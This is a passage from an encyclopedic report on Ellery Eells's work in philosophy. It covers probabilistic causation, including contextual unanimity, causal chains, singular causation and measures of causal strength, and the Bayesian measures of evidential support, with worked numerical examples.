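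Eells's definition also turned out to depend on how frequent the alternatives to a cause are, as Hitchcock showed with an example from Paul Humphreys. Patients with a disease receive a placebo, a moderate dose of a drug or a strong dose, and their chances of recovery are 20%, 40% and 90%. The definition compares getting a moderate dose with not getting one. If the other patients are evenly split between placebo and strong dose, their average chance of recovery is 55%, so the moderate dose seems to prevent recovery. It counts as a cause only if there are more than five placebos for every two strong doses. Other background factors are the same for every patient, so choosing a narrower population doesn't help. Hitchcock proposed comparing the moderate dose with a specific alternative, such as the placebo.

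Later writers have questioned whether the dispute was really about causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a disagreement about how best to use the word "cause", since Eells and Dupré agreed about which factors make a difference. Daniel Hausman, a colleague of Eells at Wisconsin, doubted that causal generalizations tell us anything about chance in nature. In *Probabilistic Causation*, he observes that people say punishment deters theft without thinking that it always does. The threat of punishment might deter theft completely in some circumstances and not at all in others, so the causation could still be deterministic. According to Weinberger, Hausman's *Probabilistic causality and causal generalizations* (2010), a chapter in the Eells memorial volume, argues that theorists of probabilistic causality were wrong to expect a theory of causal generalizations to illuminate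 causation in an indeterministic world.

If Hausman is right, contextual unanimity is even harder to satisfy. In a deterministic world, a full description of a would-be thief's circumstances settles whether the threat of punishment will deter them, and for some would-be thieves the threat makes no difference. Punishment would then deter theft, in Eells's sense, only in a population in which it deters everyone.

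Weinberger goes further and argues that Eells confused the problem of confounding, as in the barometer example, with the problem that a cause may affect different people differently. In his reply to Dupré, Eells defended unanimity as a way to control for misleading correlations, but this doesn't require holding every relevant factor fixed. Suppose that exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points for the quarter of people with a family history of it and by 10 points for everyone else. If nothing confounds the relationship, a random sample will reveal the average effect, 12.5 points, even if nobody records family history.

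Many researchers now represent causes with graphs, in which an arrow from exercise to heart disease means only that exercise affects heart disease. They then use data to find out by how much, in which direction and for whom. This approach undermines Eells's argument that unanimity is needed to rule out misleading correlations, though it can still be useful to know that a cause works in the same direction for everyone.

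### Causal chains

When causes only raise the probability of their effects, *C* can cause *F* and *F* can cause *E* without *C* causing *E*. In their 1983 paper on transitivity, Eells and Sober proved that *C* must cause *E* if *F* also screens off *C* from *E*.

For example, suppose that *C* raises the probability of *F* from 0.3 to 0.8, and that *F* raises the probability of *E* from 0.2 to 0.6. Given screening off, the probabilities of *E* are:

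- with *C*: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52;
- without *C*: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The difference, 0.20, is the product of the differences at the two steps, 0.5 × 0.4. If both steps raise the probability, so does the whole chain. For *C* to be a positive factor in Eells's sense, it must raise the probability of the effect in every background context.

The inference can fail without screening off. In *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (1995), Hitchcock considers an argument against giving students contraceptives: access to contraception causes sexual activity, sexual activity causes pregnancy, so access causes pregnancy. He supposes that access raises the probability of sexual activity from 0.4 to 0.5. But it also raises the probability that sexually active students use contraception from 0.4 to 0.8, and using contraception lowers their risk of pregnancy from 0.7 to 0.05. The overall probability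 of pregnancy falls from 0.176 to 0.09. Sexual activity doesn't screen off access from pregnancy, because access also affects pregnancy through the use of contraception.

### Particular events

In the last chapter of the 1991 book, Eells offered a separate theory of causation between particular events. He believed that claims about kinds of factor imply very little about particular events, and vice versa. Hitchcock disagreed, but he gives examples that illustrate the difference between the two kinds of claim. The runner Jim Fixx died because of his last run, but jogging doesn't generally cause death. Eating a kilogram of uranium-235 does cause death, although nobody has died that way.

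In a well-known example from a 1978 paper by Deborah Rosen, a squirrel kicks a golf ball off course, but the ball drops into the hole anyway. Kicks like this usually keep balls out of holes, so at the type level they are a negative factor. Yet this particular kick may have sent the ball in.

To decide, Eells considered only the background context that actually obtained. Instead of comparing the probability of *E* with and without the kick, he followed it through time, from just before the kick until the ball dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* sets out his four verdicts, which these made-up probabilities illustrate:

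| The ball drops in ... | Just before the kick | Just after the kick | Until it drops in |
|---|---|---|---|
| because of the kick | 0.5 | 0.8 | stays above 0.5 |
| despite the kick | 0.5 | 0.1 | gradually rises |
| independently of the kick | 0.5 | 0.5 | gradually rises |
| autonomously of the kick | 0.5 | 0.8 | falls to 0.3, then rises |

If the kick sends the ball toward a tree at just the right angle to bounce into the hole, the probability that it will drop in jumps at once and stays high, and the ball drops in because of the kick. If the ball instead rolls away and the wind slowly brings it back, it drops in despite the kick.

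The encyclopedia applies the theory to a similar case, in which a golfer slices a ball that bounces off a tree into the hole. Eells considered the ball more likely to go in once it was flying toward the tree than before the stroke, so on his theory it goes in because of the slice. But it isn't obvious that these are the right probabilities, or that our causal judgment would change if they were different. Eells also required the probability to change suddenly, and *Causation, Probability, and the Continuity Bind* argues that no such requirement is tenable.

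Hitchcock based his main criticism on a story by the statistician I. J. Good. Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff, with a 90% chance of killing Sherlock Holmes below. Watson, who can't see Holmes, gets there first and pushes it in a random direction, which reduces the chance to 10%. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. Pushes like Watson's tend to save lives, but we would still say that this one caused Holmes's death.

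To apply Eells's theory, Hitchcock adds that the boulder can fall to the left, with a 98% chance of killing Holmes, or to the right, with a 2% chance. If it falls left, the probability of death jumps just after Watson's push, so on Eells's theory Holmes dies because of the push. If it falls right and kills him by a fluke, he dies despite the push. But people judge that Watson caused the death before they have heard about left and right. Hitchcock argues that such judgments can't support a theory whose result depends on this detail. These judgments were also the main reason for having a separate theory of particular events.

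Eells could reply that anyone who hears that the boulder crushed Holmes will imagine it falling toward him. He would still have to explain why it sounds equally true that Holmes died despite Watson's push. Hitchcock's explanation is that Watson's push made death more likely than if nobody had pushed the boulder, but less likely than if Moriarty had. Since the same comparisons work for kinds of event, Hitchcock concludes that one probabilistic theory can cover both single events and kinds of event.

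Douglas Ehring had raised a different problem in 1994: preemption, in which one cause produces an effect before another can. Suppose Ann throws a rock that has a 90% chance of breaking a window, and a moment later Ben throws another, which raises the chance to 99%. Ann's rock breaks the window and Ben's flies through the empty frame. The probability rises when Ben throws and stays high until the window breaks, so on Eells's conditions the window seems to break because of Ben's throw.

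Eells took up preemption in *Propensity trajectories, preemption, and the identity of events* (2002), using a particular conception of events. How we conceive of events matters because we might say that if Ben's rock had broken the window, that would have been a different event from the one that occurred. Ben's throw would then never have raised the probability of the actual breaking. But if events differ so easily, anything that slightly affects how a window breaks will seem to be a cause of its breaking.

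### How strong is a cause?

Eells disparaged average effects, but he also defined a measure of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his 1991 book he calls the difference between the two sides of Dupré's inequality the "Average Degree of Causal Significance". For the rare gene, the difference is 9.95% − 1.09%, or 8.86 percentage points.

Later writers have attached his name to a simpler formula, P(*E*|*C*) − P(*E*|not-*C*), which is one of seven measures of causal strength that Sprenger compares. The measures can rank two causes differently. If one cause raises a risk from 1% to 10% and another raises a risk from 50% to 70%, the first is stronger when measured by the ratio of the probabilities (10 against 1.4), but the second is stronger when measured by their difference (20 percentage points against 9).

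Sprenger argues that the difference is the only adequate measure of how much a cause changes the probability of its effect. One argument concerns outcomes that exclude each other, such as passing with honors and getting an ordinary pass. If extra assignments make both more likely, their causal strength for passing should be greater than for either result alone. If they make honors more likely but an ordinary pass less likely, their causal strength for passing should be less than for honors alone. Sprenger proves that only difference measures meet these conditions, provided that causal strength depends only on the effect's probability given the cause and given some alternative to it. In an earlier version, *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2016), Sprenger called the formula "Eells' difference measure" but held that no single measure could satisfy every natural condition.

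Sprenger's version uses the probabilities that would result from intervening to bring about or prevent the cause. In the barometer example, the plain formula gives the needle a strength of 0.73 − 0.17 = 0.56. Sprenger's version gives zero, because moving the needle by hand would not change the chance of a storm. Averaging over high and low pressure, as Eells did, also gives zero.

Sprenger leaves open whether the measure suits particular events, and recent work on such events uses other quantities. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) starts from the "probability of necessity", the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both in fact happened. In an example about a bank's decisions, this probability is 0.18 for an applicant's credit and only 0.045 for her gender, even though the bank never looked at her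 credit.

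## How strongly does a piece of evidence support a hypothesis?

### Measures of support

Measuring the strength of evidence raises much the same problems as measuring the strength of a cause. Bayesians hold that evidence *E* supports a hypothesis *H*, for a given person, if P(*H*|*E*) > P(*H*), and counts against *H* if P(*H*|*E*) < P(*H*). They also call support "confirmation", but in this sense a positive test can confirm that someone has a rare disease even if the disease remains unlikely.

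Philosophers have proposed many measures of how much *E* supports *H*. Eells was most concerned with these:

- the difference measure, *d* = P(*H*|*E*) − P(*H*);
- the ratio measure, *r* = log[P(*H*|*E*) / P(*H*)];
- the likelihood-ratio measure, *l* = log[P(*E*|*H*) / P(*E*|not-*H*)];
- *s* = P(*H*|*E*) − P(*H*|not-*E*).

Taking logarithms makes *r* and *l*, like *d* and *s*, positive when *E* supports *H*, negative when *E* counts against *H*, and zero when *E* is irrelevant to *H*. The measure *s* has the same form as the measure of causal strength named after Eells, with the evidence in place of the cause.

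All four measures agree on whether *E* supports *H*, but they can disagree about how much. Christensen's *Measuring Confirmation* (1999) discusses the following changes in the probability of a hypothesis. For comparison, this report adds the likelihood ratio, which equals the odds on *H* after learning *E* divided by the odds before, and gives the ratios without logarithms.

| Change in P(*H*) | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
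|---|---|---|---|
| one in a billion to 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 million | 10.1 million |
| 0.26 to 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0009 | 10 | 10.01 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 81 |

A rise in a hypothesis's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred seems far more momentous than a rise from 26% to 27%, but the differences are almost equal. A rise from 10% to 90% seems more impressive than one from 0.01% to 0.1%, although its ratio is smaller. Sober credited this second comparison to Eells. The likelihood ratio fits both intuitions. Christensen suspected that the ordinary notion of support is indeterminate, like financial support for a political candidate, which we could measure in dollars or as a share of the candidate's funds.

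### The reply to Popper and Miller

Karl Popper and David Miller had argued in 1983 that evidence never gives a hypothesis inductive support at all. Any hypothesis *H* is equivalent to the conjunction of "*H* or *E*" and "*H* or not-*E*", and the support that *E* gives *H*, measured by *d*, is the sum of the support it gives these two parts. *E* entails the first part and, leaving aside extreme probabilities, always makes the second less probable. Popper and Miller concluded that all positive support is deductive. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, replied with two numerical examples:

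| | *H* | *H* or *E* | *H* or not-*E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.8 to 0.6 |
| Example 2 | 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.8 to 0.6 |

The logical relations are the same in both examples, but *E* raises the probability of "*H* or *E*" by 0.3 in one and by 0.1 in the other. The entailment explains why the probability ends up at 1, but not how far it had to rise. Eells argued that deductive support is all or nothing, so a quantity that comes in degrees must measure something else. He thus answered Popper and Miller's conclusion without disputing their algebra. He left to others the question of whether "*H* or not-*E*" is really the part of *H* that goes beyond the evidence.

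### The problem of old evidence

In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that scientists often support new theories with facts they already know. For example, Einstein's theory of gravitation gained support from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. But if someone is certain of *E*, then P(*E*) = 1 and P(*H* and *E*) = P(*H*), so

P(*H*|*E*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*) = P(*H*).

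Known facts therefore seem to support no hypothesis. Being slightly less than certain of them hardly helps. Christensen calculates that if P(*E*) is 0.99 and P(*H*) is 0.75, the likelihood ratio can't be more than about 1.04.

One response to the problem of old evidence is to ask how much *E* would support *H* if we didn't already know *E*. Eells wanted to avoid this approach in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), because there may be no fact about what someone would have believed without knowing *E*. Without *E*, nobody might have come up with the theory, or the person might have died because knowing *E* once saved their life.

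Instead, Eells divided the problem into cases, as he had in a 1985 paper. The first part of each case's name refers to how long ago the theory and the evidence were first both available, and the second part to whether the evidence was new at that time.

| Case | Eells's name | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| The theory came first, and the evidence is now familiar | Old new evidence | *E* raised confidence in the theory when we learned it, so it is still evidence |
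| The evidence came first, and the theory is new | New old evidence | If the theory's author designed it to explain *E*, *E* gives no support; otherwise, discovering how the theory relates to *E* can support it |
| The evidence came first, and the theory is now familiar | Old old evidence | Whatever supported the theory when it was new is still evidence for it |

In the first case, Eells distinguished confirmation, which happens when we learn something, from the lasting status of being evidence. On his account, whether *E* is evidence for a theory can depend on when we learned it. Suppose the theory has a probability of 0.5 initially, 0.7 given *E*, 0.9 given another fact *F*, and 0.8 given both. If we learn *E* first, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and becomes evidence for the theory. If we learn *F* first, *E* lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and becomes evidence against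 it. For readers who disliked this result, Eells offered an alternative, suggested by Skyrms, that compares the theory's probability given all our evidence with its probability given everything except *E*. *E* then counts against the theory in either order.

Eells's answer is harder to accept for theories designed to explain *E*, because it implies that *E* itself doesn't support them. The rationale for a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a theory built to fit a fact runs no risk of getting it wrong. Eells allowed that such a theory could gain support from its simplicity, from other evidence or from the fact that it explains *E*. But one of Glymour's examples was the support that Kepler's second and third laws gave Newton's theory of gravitation. If Newton designed his theory to explain those laws, Eells would have to say that the laws themselves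 didn't support it.

For theories with some other origin, Eells adopted an idea that Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey had developed in 1983, that the theory gets its support from the discovery that it implies *E*. To make such a discovery possible, Bayesians have to give up the usual assumption that a rational person is certain of every logical truth. Garber required certainty only about truths in a limited formal language. Eells objected that a person would then have to recognize enormously complicated truths in that language, but could doubt a simple one outside it, such as "everything that is *F* is *F*". Ian Hacking had proposed a weaker standard, that people are rational as long as they aren't aware of any inconsistency in their degrees of belief. Eells thought this was too weak. He wanted a standard based on how complicated the logical facts are, but he didn't develop one.

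Jeffrey had tried to state the conditions under which discovering that a theory implies *E* should raise our confidence in the theory. One was that merely learning that the theory implies something about the subject, whether true or false, shouldn't lower our confidence. Eells argued that this is too strict. Suppose a physicist gives a theory a probability of 0.6 and, before doing the calculation, thinks it as likely to contradict Mercury's known orbit as to imply it. If she learns only that it does one or the other, she should lower her confidence to 0.5 at most, because the theory is false if it contradicts the orbit. But learning that it implies the orbit could raise her confidence to, say, 0.9.

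Eells doubted that any general condition would cover every case. In one of Jeffrey's examples, a theory of acupuncture implies the correct value for the effect of gravity on the color of light. This implication would make the theory less credible, because a theory that implies something so remote from its subject probably implies everything, and so contradicts itself.

John Earman objected that this approach changes the subject, because Einstein's theory was supported by Mercury's orbit, not by a fact about logic. Eells could reply that the orbit still matters, since discovering that a theory implies a particular orbit supports the theory only if we believe that the planet follows that orbit.

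### Christensen's measure

Christensen argued that the problem of old evidence would remain even for someone who had always known every logical truth. She would never discover that a theory implied a known fact, but some of her confident beliefs would still support others. Eells had already answered in 1985 that the supporting beliefs are evidence because they raised her confidence in the others in the past. Christensen objected to this answer with the example of a man who finds deer droppings in a wood and then a shed antler.

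Suppose the man starts out 50% confident that deer live there, and each find is 100 times as likely if they do as if they don't, independently of the other. The droppings raise his confidence to about 99%, and the antler then raises it only to about 99.99%. Afterwards, the antler seems just as good evidence as the droppings, even though it didn't raise his confidence much. Christensen acknowledged that Eells may have meant only to say whether something is evidence, not how strong it is.

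Skyrms's alternative rates the two finds equally, but it makes both look weak, because each adds only about 0.01 to the probability given the other. The likelihood ratio would have served Eells better, since it is 100 for each find when the man makes it, whichever comes first.

Christensen proposed using *s*, which equals *d* divided by P(not-*E*). The division corrects for how little the probability of *E* can still rise. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die out of sight. The probability of an odd number is 2/3 if the number is three or less and 1/3 if it is higher, so *s* is 1/3. If a reliable informant then makes us 99% sure that the number is three or less, *d* falls from 1/6 to about 0.003, but *s* is still 1/3.

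Even so, Christensen didn't think *s* was a correct account of support. Once the man is nearly certain about the droppings, *s* for the antler falls to about 0.01, and once he is nearly certain about both, neither gives much support by this measure. Christensen concluded that we ordinarily distinguish specific evidence from background beliefs, and that we can't tell from a person's degrees of belief which is which.

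In their 2000 paper, Eells and Fitelson criticized *s* because it can assign different degrees of support to two pieces of evidence that make a hypothesis equally probable. Climenhaga (2012), in *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation*, reports that their only argument against allowing this was that many Bayesian solutions to other problems rule it out. One such problem is the ravens paradox, the puzzle of how a white shoe could be evidence that all ravens are black. Climenhaga observes that the argument is weak, because a defender of *s* could reject those solutions.

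Climenhaga gave a better example, in which a police officer suspects that a murderer escaped through a forest and finds the weapon there, in one of a hundred equal sectors. Given the example's probabilities, "the weapon is in the forest" and "the weapon is in sector 12 of the forest" both raise the probability of the officer's hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9986. But *s* is 0.77 for the vaguer report and only 0.50 for the more precise one. The sector is irrelevant to the hypothesis, so mentioning it shouldn't weaken the evidence.

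Christensen suggested to Climenhaga a possible defense of *s*, that evidence supports a hypothesis by removing the doubts we would have if the evidence were false. Not finding the weapon in sector 12 would hardly trouble the officer, but its absence from the whole forest would. Climenhaga replied that the precise report removes both doubts, because a weapon in sector 12 is also in the forest. This reply seems decisive against *s* as a general measure of support. It is less clearly so against James Joyce's view that *d* and *s* answer different questions, since we may sometimes want to know how much depends on whether a particular statement is true.

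More recently, Climenhaga approaches old evidence differently, interpreting P(*H*|*E*) as the degree to which *E* supports *H* regardless of what anyone believes. *E* can then still support *H* even when someone is already certain of *E*. But Eells couldn't have accepted this solution without giving up his view that the probabilities in confirmation theory are personal degrees of belief.

### The symmetry test

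Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, found a simpler way to choose between measures. Let *c*(*H*, *E*) be the degree to which *E* supports *H*. They considered four possible symmetries:

- Evidence symmetry: *c*(*H*, *E*) = −*c*(*H*, not-*E*). Evidence supports a hypothesis as strongly as its absence would count against it.
- Commutativity: *c*(*H*, *E*) = *c*(*E*, *H*). *E* supports *H* as strongly as *H* supports *E*.
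- Hypothesis symmetry: *c*(*H*, *E*) = −*c*(not-*H*, *E*). *E* supports *H* as strongly as it counts against the negation of *H*.
- Total symmetry: *c*(*H*, *E*) = *c*(not-*H*, not-*E*). *E* supports *H* as strongly as not-*E* supports not-*H*.

They rejected all of these except hypothesis symmetry, using the example of a card drawn at random from a standard deck. Let *E* be "the card is the seven of spades" and *H* be "the card is black". Learning *E* raises the probability of *H* from 0.5 to 1. Learning not-*E* lowers it only to 25/51, or about 0.49, because 25 of the other 51 cards are black. The seven of spades is thus strong evidence for a black card, while its absence is almost no evidence against one. The difference measure reflects this, with values of 0.5 and about −0.01. But for *E*,

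*s* = 1 − 25/51 = 26/51 ≈ 0.51,

and for not-*E* it is −0.51. Anyone who used *s* would have to say that the two pieces of news were equally strong.

The same card is a counterexample to commutativity. Learning that the card is black raises the probability that it is the seven of spades only from 1/52 to 1/26, so it is weak evidence for that card. Yet *r* has the same value in both directions, because each piece of information doubles the probability of the other. Total symmetry fails too, since learning that the card isn't the seven of spades barely supports the hypothesis that it is red.

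Eells and Fitelson note that a report from a very reliable but fallible assistant would make the same point as the seven of spades, even though the report wouldn't prove that the card is black. In another of their examples, someone is almost certain that all ravens are black. A raven of another color would refute this hypothesis, but learning that some object is not such a raven would hardly support it.

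Their case for hypothesis symmetry was more tentative. They argued that if *H* gains probability, not-*H* must lose exactly as much, because there is "only so much credence to pass around". This comes close to assuming the difference measure, since it compares gains and losses by subtraction. But the other conditions were enough to reject *s*, *r* and Rudolf Carnap's measure, P(*H* and *E*) − P(*H*)P(*E*).

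| Measure | Evidence symmetry | Commutativity | Hypothesis symmetry | Total symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | no | no | yes | no |
| *r* | no | yes | no | no |
| *l* | no | no | yes | no |
| *s* | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Carnap's | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Desired result | no | no | yes | no |

Only *d* and *l* have the desired combination.

### Which measure is left?

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) proposed another measure, *Z*. When *E* raises the probability of *H*, *Z* is the rise divided by the largest possible rise, (P(*H*|*E*) − P(*H*)) / (1 − P(*H*)). When *E* lowers the probability, *Z* is the fall divided by the largest possible fall, with a negative sign. In the card example, *Z* is 1 if the evidence is that the card is the seven of spades and −1/51 if the evidence is that it is not. *Z* also passes the other parts of the 2002 test, so at least three different measures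 pass it.

Supporters of *Z* have also defended part of commutativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their reasoning to deductive logic. If *E* entails *H*, *H* need not entail *E*, but if *E* refutes *H*, then *H* refutes *E*. By analogy, Crupi and Tentori require commutativity whenever evidence counts against a hypothesis. For example, the seven of spades refutes "the card is red", and a red card refutes "the card is the seven of spades". *Z* is −1 in both directions, whereas *d* is −0.5 in one and about −0.02 in the other. Eells and Fitelson's counterexample concerns positive support, so it doesn't apply to this restricted requirement.

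According to the encyclopedia entry, which cites work up to 2025, there seems to be a consensus that *r* is inadequate. The 2002 paper is among the works it cites for this. The entry then covers only *d*, *l* and *Z*, each of which still has defenders. Given some basic assumptions, each measure follows from a further condition. For example, the likelihood ratio follows if we require a piece of evidence to give the same support whether or not we already have another, independent piece, as with the droppings and the antler. Some philosophers think that different measures capture different kinds of support.

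Outside philosophy, Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, argue that the likelihood ratio is the best measure of the value of evidence in court. In statistics, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, observe that no single measure has satisfied everyone, and propose the e-value. An e-value is like the payoff from a one-dollar bet against a hypothesis, on terms that give the bettor no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. A large payoff is evidence against the hypothesis, but a small one need not be evidence for it, because the bettor may have bet too cautiously. Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with older measures on 21 criteria, some from Bayesian confirmation theory, and find that e-values meet many but not all.
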